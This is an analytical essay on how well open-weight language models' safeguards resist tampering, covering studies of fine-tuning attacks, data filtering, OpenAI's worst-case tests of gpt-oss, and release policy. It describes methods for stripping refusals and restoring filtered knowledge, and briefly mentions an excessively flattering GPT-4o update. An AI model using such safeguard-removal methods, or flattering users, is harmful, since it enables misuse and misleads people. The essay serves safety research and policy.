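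Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers build these defences. Each one protects against a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes or trains for a short time, and after release nothing holds a real attacker to those limits. This explanation is persuasive, but the team ran each combination only once, used one harmful dataset, and did not include TAR or RepNoise among the six methods tested. Attackers may not even need to train for longer, since *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences which leave harmful knowledge in the model can also fail against attacks that need no training.

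### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model's knowledge is the problem, the natural remedy is to leave that knowledge out of its training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

Their filter first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which they used another language model to compile from papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training set. In the full version, a small language model then selects which of the flagged documents to discard. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, so the extra computing would be a poor argument against making filtering a condition of release. The strongest filter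 skips the second step and discards every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. This inevitably removes some harmless biology, but the researchers saw no loss of general ability on standard tests.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can do far better than chance (25%) without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On this harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

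The filtered models then substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which develops a filter for individual tokens instead of whole documents, also puts the advantage at tenfold. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' biothreat knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text.

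This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive serious tampering, but it covers only some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better. Filtering out rare knowledge would also do little to prevent scams or propaganda, which don't require it.

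Filtering also fails if somebody supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract first. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This failure may matter little where the information is easy to find, since the user could read it without the model. It would matter more for a model that could work out something new from scattered papers.

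The experiment also used weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half the WMDP biology questions right, and none of the models had the usual training to follow instructions. A much more capable model might work out some of what was filtered out from the biology left in its training data.

### Retests of data filtering in 2026

O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so others could test attacks on them. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ran a much shorter attack that trained the models on WMDP questions instead of scientific text. On held-out questions, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the filtered model 45.3%. After they rewrote the filtered model's weights in a way that left its answers unchanged and attacked it again, it scored 54.0%.

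The rewriting works because different sets of weights can compute the same thing, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Fine-tuning acts on the weights, so two models that answer every question identically can still learn at different speeds. A slow recovery may therefore partly reflect which of the equivalent sets of weights the developer happened to use.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee that recovery will be slow. In their simplest example, *x* is either 1 or −1, the right answer is *x*, and the model predicts *ax*. If *a* = 0, the model always outputs zero, so its output contains no information about the answer. But the attacker's loss is (*a* − 1)²/2, which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every prediction correct. A language model is far more complicated, but the example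 rules out a universal guarantee.

Rosati and colleagues suggest at one point that filtering may provide little or no resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account, but their experiment is too small to establish this. With only three runs per condition and 100 held-back questions, the remaining six-point gap could be chance or a real advantage for the filter. Training on multiple-choice questions may also teach a model to exploit the shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove. Elsewhere, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs, which seems right.

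A more serious problem for filtering is how little an attack can cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost of this fine-tuning rose with model size, but even for the largest model it was no more than about $80 in computing.

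Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens and attacked it with about 300 million, or roughly one for every 1,800 used in training. If a durable safeguard should make misuse cost nearly as much as training a new model, filtering is still very far from meeting that standard.

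O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They place more hope in the difficulty of getting the data. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They offer this as a conjecture. It is plausible for knowledge that only a few experts have, but nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would need to be.

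### Suppressing knowledge during training

Filtering may also work better when combined with other training. O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of false biology and found no convincing benefit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler method. They filtered out medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained the model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

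They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed for the model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens to overcome filtering alone and 2.09 million to overcome DETER, about 20 times as many. Applying an unlearning method after training raised this only to 0.15 million. DETER barely changed the model's predictions of general text, but the model did somewhat worse on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine.

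DETER's advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. This is encouraging because most defences have looked worse under closer testing. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. DETER's lead also depended on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, DETER ended up level with token-level filtering.

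## What developers and governments should do about releases

With every safeguard researchers have tested, misusing an open-weight model still costs far less than training one. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. FAR.AI and OpenAI both start from that assumption. It is harder to judge how much danger the altered model would add to what people can already do, and to decide what to do when that added danger is unknown.

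### Testing the model without its safeguards

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues advise developers to run an "evil twin evaluation" on every model that users can fine-tune, open or closed. The developer tests for dangerous abilities before and after safety training, and attacks the finished model in many ways, including by fine-tuning it. The developer then assesses the risk as if the model would help with any request as well as it can.

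Murphy and colleagues argue in part that a false sense of safety is dangerous. A company or government that trusts a safeguard may accept a more capable model than it otherwise would, and discover the mistake only after great harm. They also think that attackers often have the advantage, because one remaining weakness is enough for an attack to succeed. They want society to work out in advance when a model's harmful uses would outweigh its beneficial ones, so that nobody passes that point by accident.

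The advice on testing is sound, and following it costs little compared with training a model. Setting the threshold is much harder. Murphy and colleagues do not say what it should be or who should set it, and harms and benefits on this scale are difficult to measure in the same units. Each developer uses its own threshold until there is an agreed one.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did something close to an evil twin evaluation before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security. They assumed an attacker with expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not train such a model from scratch. This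 attacker is far stronger than those in most academic tests.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while largely preserving the model's abilities. They then trained it further in biology, where they also taught it to make better use of a web browser, and in security, where they had it practise on hacking competitions.

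OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In computer security it scored below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

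The other comparison was with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but not by much. On SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, without substantially advancing them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

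The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, since the researchers did not fine-tune the competitors similarly. Scoring below o3 shows that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's danger threshold, if o3 was too. It does not show that publishing gpt-oss added little risk, because people could use o3 only through OpenAI's own services, where the company could watch for misuse.

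The study may also have missed the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself. Even so, the study was a much better basis for a release than the refusal rates other developers had been reporting, which describe only the model as published.

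### What a release adds

Defenders of open weights usually argue from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing it, in which an analyst identifies a specific threat, assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it, and then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The paper found that research at the time was insufficient to show how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, but did not recommend restricting open weights at that time.

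Releasing weights also has benefits that a closed service can't easily match. A hospital or company can run a downloaded model on its own machines and keep its data there. Outsiders can study the model directly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Open weights also spread control over the technology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on phones without a signal.

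Mozilla is an advocate, but these benefits are real. Many of them don't depend on the most powerful models. A model small enough to fit on a phone is unlikely to be near any threshold for catastrophic misuse, so a rule confined to the most capable models would not affect the farmers, though it would be a considerably greater burden on safety researchers and companies competing with the leading laboratories.

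Marginal risk has a weakness of its own, which Wallace and colleagues point out. A series of releases can each add very little and together add a great deal. Suppose that *H* is the harm people could do with all the models published so far, and *m* is the amount by which one release raises it. Over *n* releases,

*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ = *H*ₙ − *H*₀

Limiting the marginal risk of each release does not limit the total risk. If every developer may beat the best public model by four points on some test of dangerous knowledge, ten successive releases can raise the best public score by forty points while each stays within the limit. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

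If other developers keep publishing their models, one developer's restraint often won't stop openly available models from improving. The value of withholding a model therefore depends on how soon somebody else will release one as good.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

At the end of 2026, the leading open-weight models are months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index as each leading open-weight model. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

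Other measures give a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, put the lag in computer security at six to seven months for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the headline figures may understate the lag. Raschka also notes that laboratories may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything.

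Amazon published Ergo on December 1, nearly four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. Judged by general ability alone, Ergo gave a would-be attacker almost nothing new. Kimi did raise the baseline, and the developer of the best closed model would raise it further by publishing that model's weights. A rule based on marginal risk can therefore forbid one release and permit the release of a very similar model a month later. That is logical, but it rewards developers who wait for somebody else to release first. A general index is also a poor guide to particular dangers, because a model that trails overall could still be the best available at virology.

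### Buying time

Even if withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities by only a few months, defenders may be able to use that time. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

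Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so its opinion of open weights deserves some caution. But there is independent evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous in cybersecurity. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that it could attack recent versions of Firefox using flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The computing cost $1,000. The result also shows a limit to giving defenders a head start, because finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix.

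Staged release is a compromise that still allows the model to be published eventually. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the developer gives partial access first, so that it can watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan while it still can. However, a trial through a company's servers will reveal little about tampering unless the testers can fine-tune the model. Staging works best with an evil twin evaluation, and it requires a developer who is prepared to stop the release.

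Another option is to release a capable model that never learned the dangerous material. Data filtering has the best record of any safeguard so far, although a cheap attack can undo it when the attacker has suitable data. Its success also depends on how the developer filters the data. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as a comparable one without that reduction. Filtering may not be a solution for a model like GLM-5.3, whose dangerous skills defenders also need.

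Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level. They say developers will then probably need new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning, to keep releasing models safely. On present evidence, those methods are not ready, so a developer whose model reaches that level has a strong reason to keep the weights private.

### Who has to prove what

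Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. FAR.AI puts it on the developer, who has to assume that the model will do anything it is capable of. The marginal-risk approach puts more of it on people who want restrictions, because they have to show that a release makes a particular harm worse.

By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because a month is short and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used.

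There is also some evidence of harm from other open-weight models. In a joint November report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public accounts that an attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. Image generators already meet the demand for evidence of actual harm, since Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

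The best argument for putting the burden on the developer is that an open-weight release can't be undone. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version, which it could not have done with its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to *Security Stress Test* by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), FAR.AI takes this into account when it discloses flaws. It reports patchable flaws to the developer and shares unpatchable ones with the wider community so that others can prepare.

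A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but cannot recall one it has published. This is a reason to wait only if the developer will learn something in the meantime or others will use the time to strengthen their defences. Waiting also deprives people who would have used the model well. Developers should have to show that a release is safe when it would be the first open model with a new and dangerous ability. Demanding the same proof for a model clearly weaker than existing open ones would achieve very little.

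### Hosting platforms

Once the weights are public, the sites that distribute them are one of the few places where anyone can still intervene. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Its policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

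In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly advertised for offensive hacking. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not explain why. Enforcing the existing policy consistently would be a reasonable start, but creators can easily satisfy a rule about advertising by changing a model's description.

A ban on all models without refusals would go further, and would also affect researchers who study how refusal works. It wouldn't stop a skilled criminal from making one, but Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals making these models for themselves is different from a platform offering them to everybody. That seems right, because most people who might misuse a model have never fine-tuned one, and removing the finished versions would at least make them search harder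 for one.

### What governments are doing

US officials' worry about open weights is largely about China. The House committees' report says that safeguards on Zhipu's model "can be stripped away for a few thousand dollars in compute". That is more than the $200 attack on Llama 2 in 2023, but a serious criminal could afford it. The chairmen also say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to trail by six months in areas such as cybersecurity. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that this claim is overstated.

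Most of the report concerns dependence on Chinese suppliers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the investigators it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and that DoorDash estimated replacing one Chinese model could take six months. The chairmen propose a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. Congress was already considering a bill with a similar aim in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Mozilla reports that Washington had also debated banning open weights and decided against it.

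American open-weight models might well reduce dependence on China, but an attacker can fine-tune away an American model's refusals as easily as a Chinese model's. If the American models were better than the Chinese ones, releasing them would also give everyone, including attackers, a more capable model to start from. A government that pays for such models could make the funding conditional on an evil twin evaluation.

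The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act's text doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing to include fine-tuning, but testing an open-weight model without it would leave out the attack most likely to succeed.
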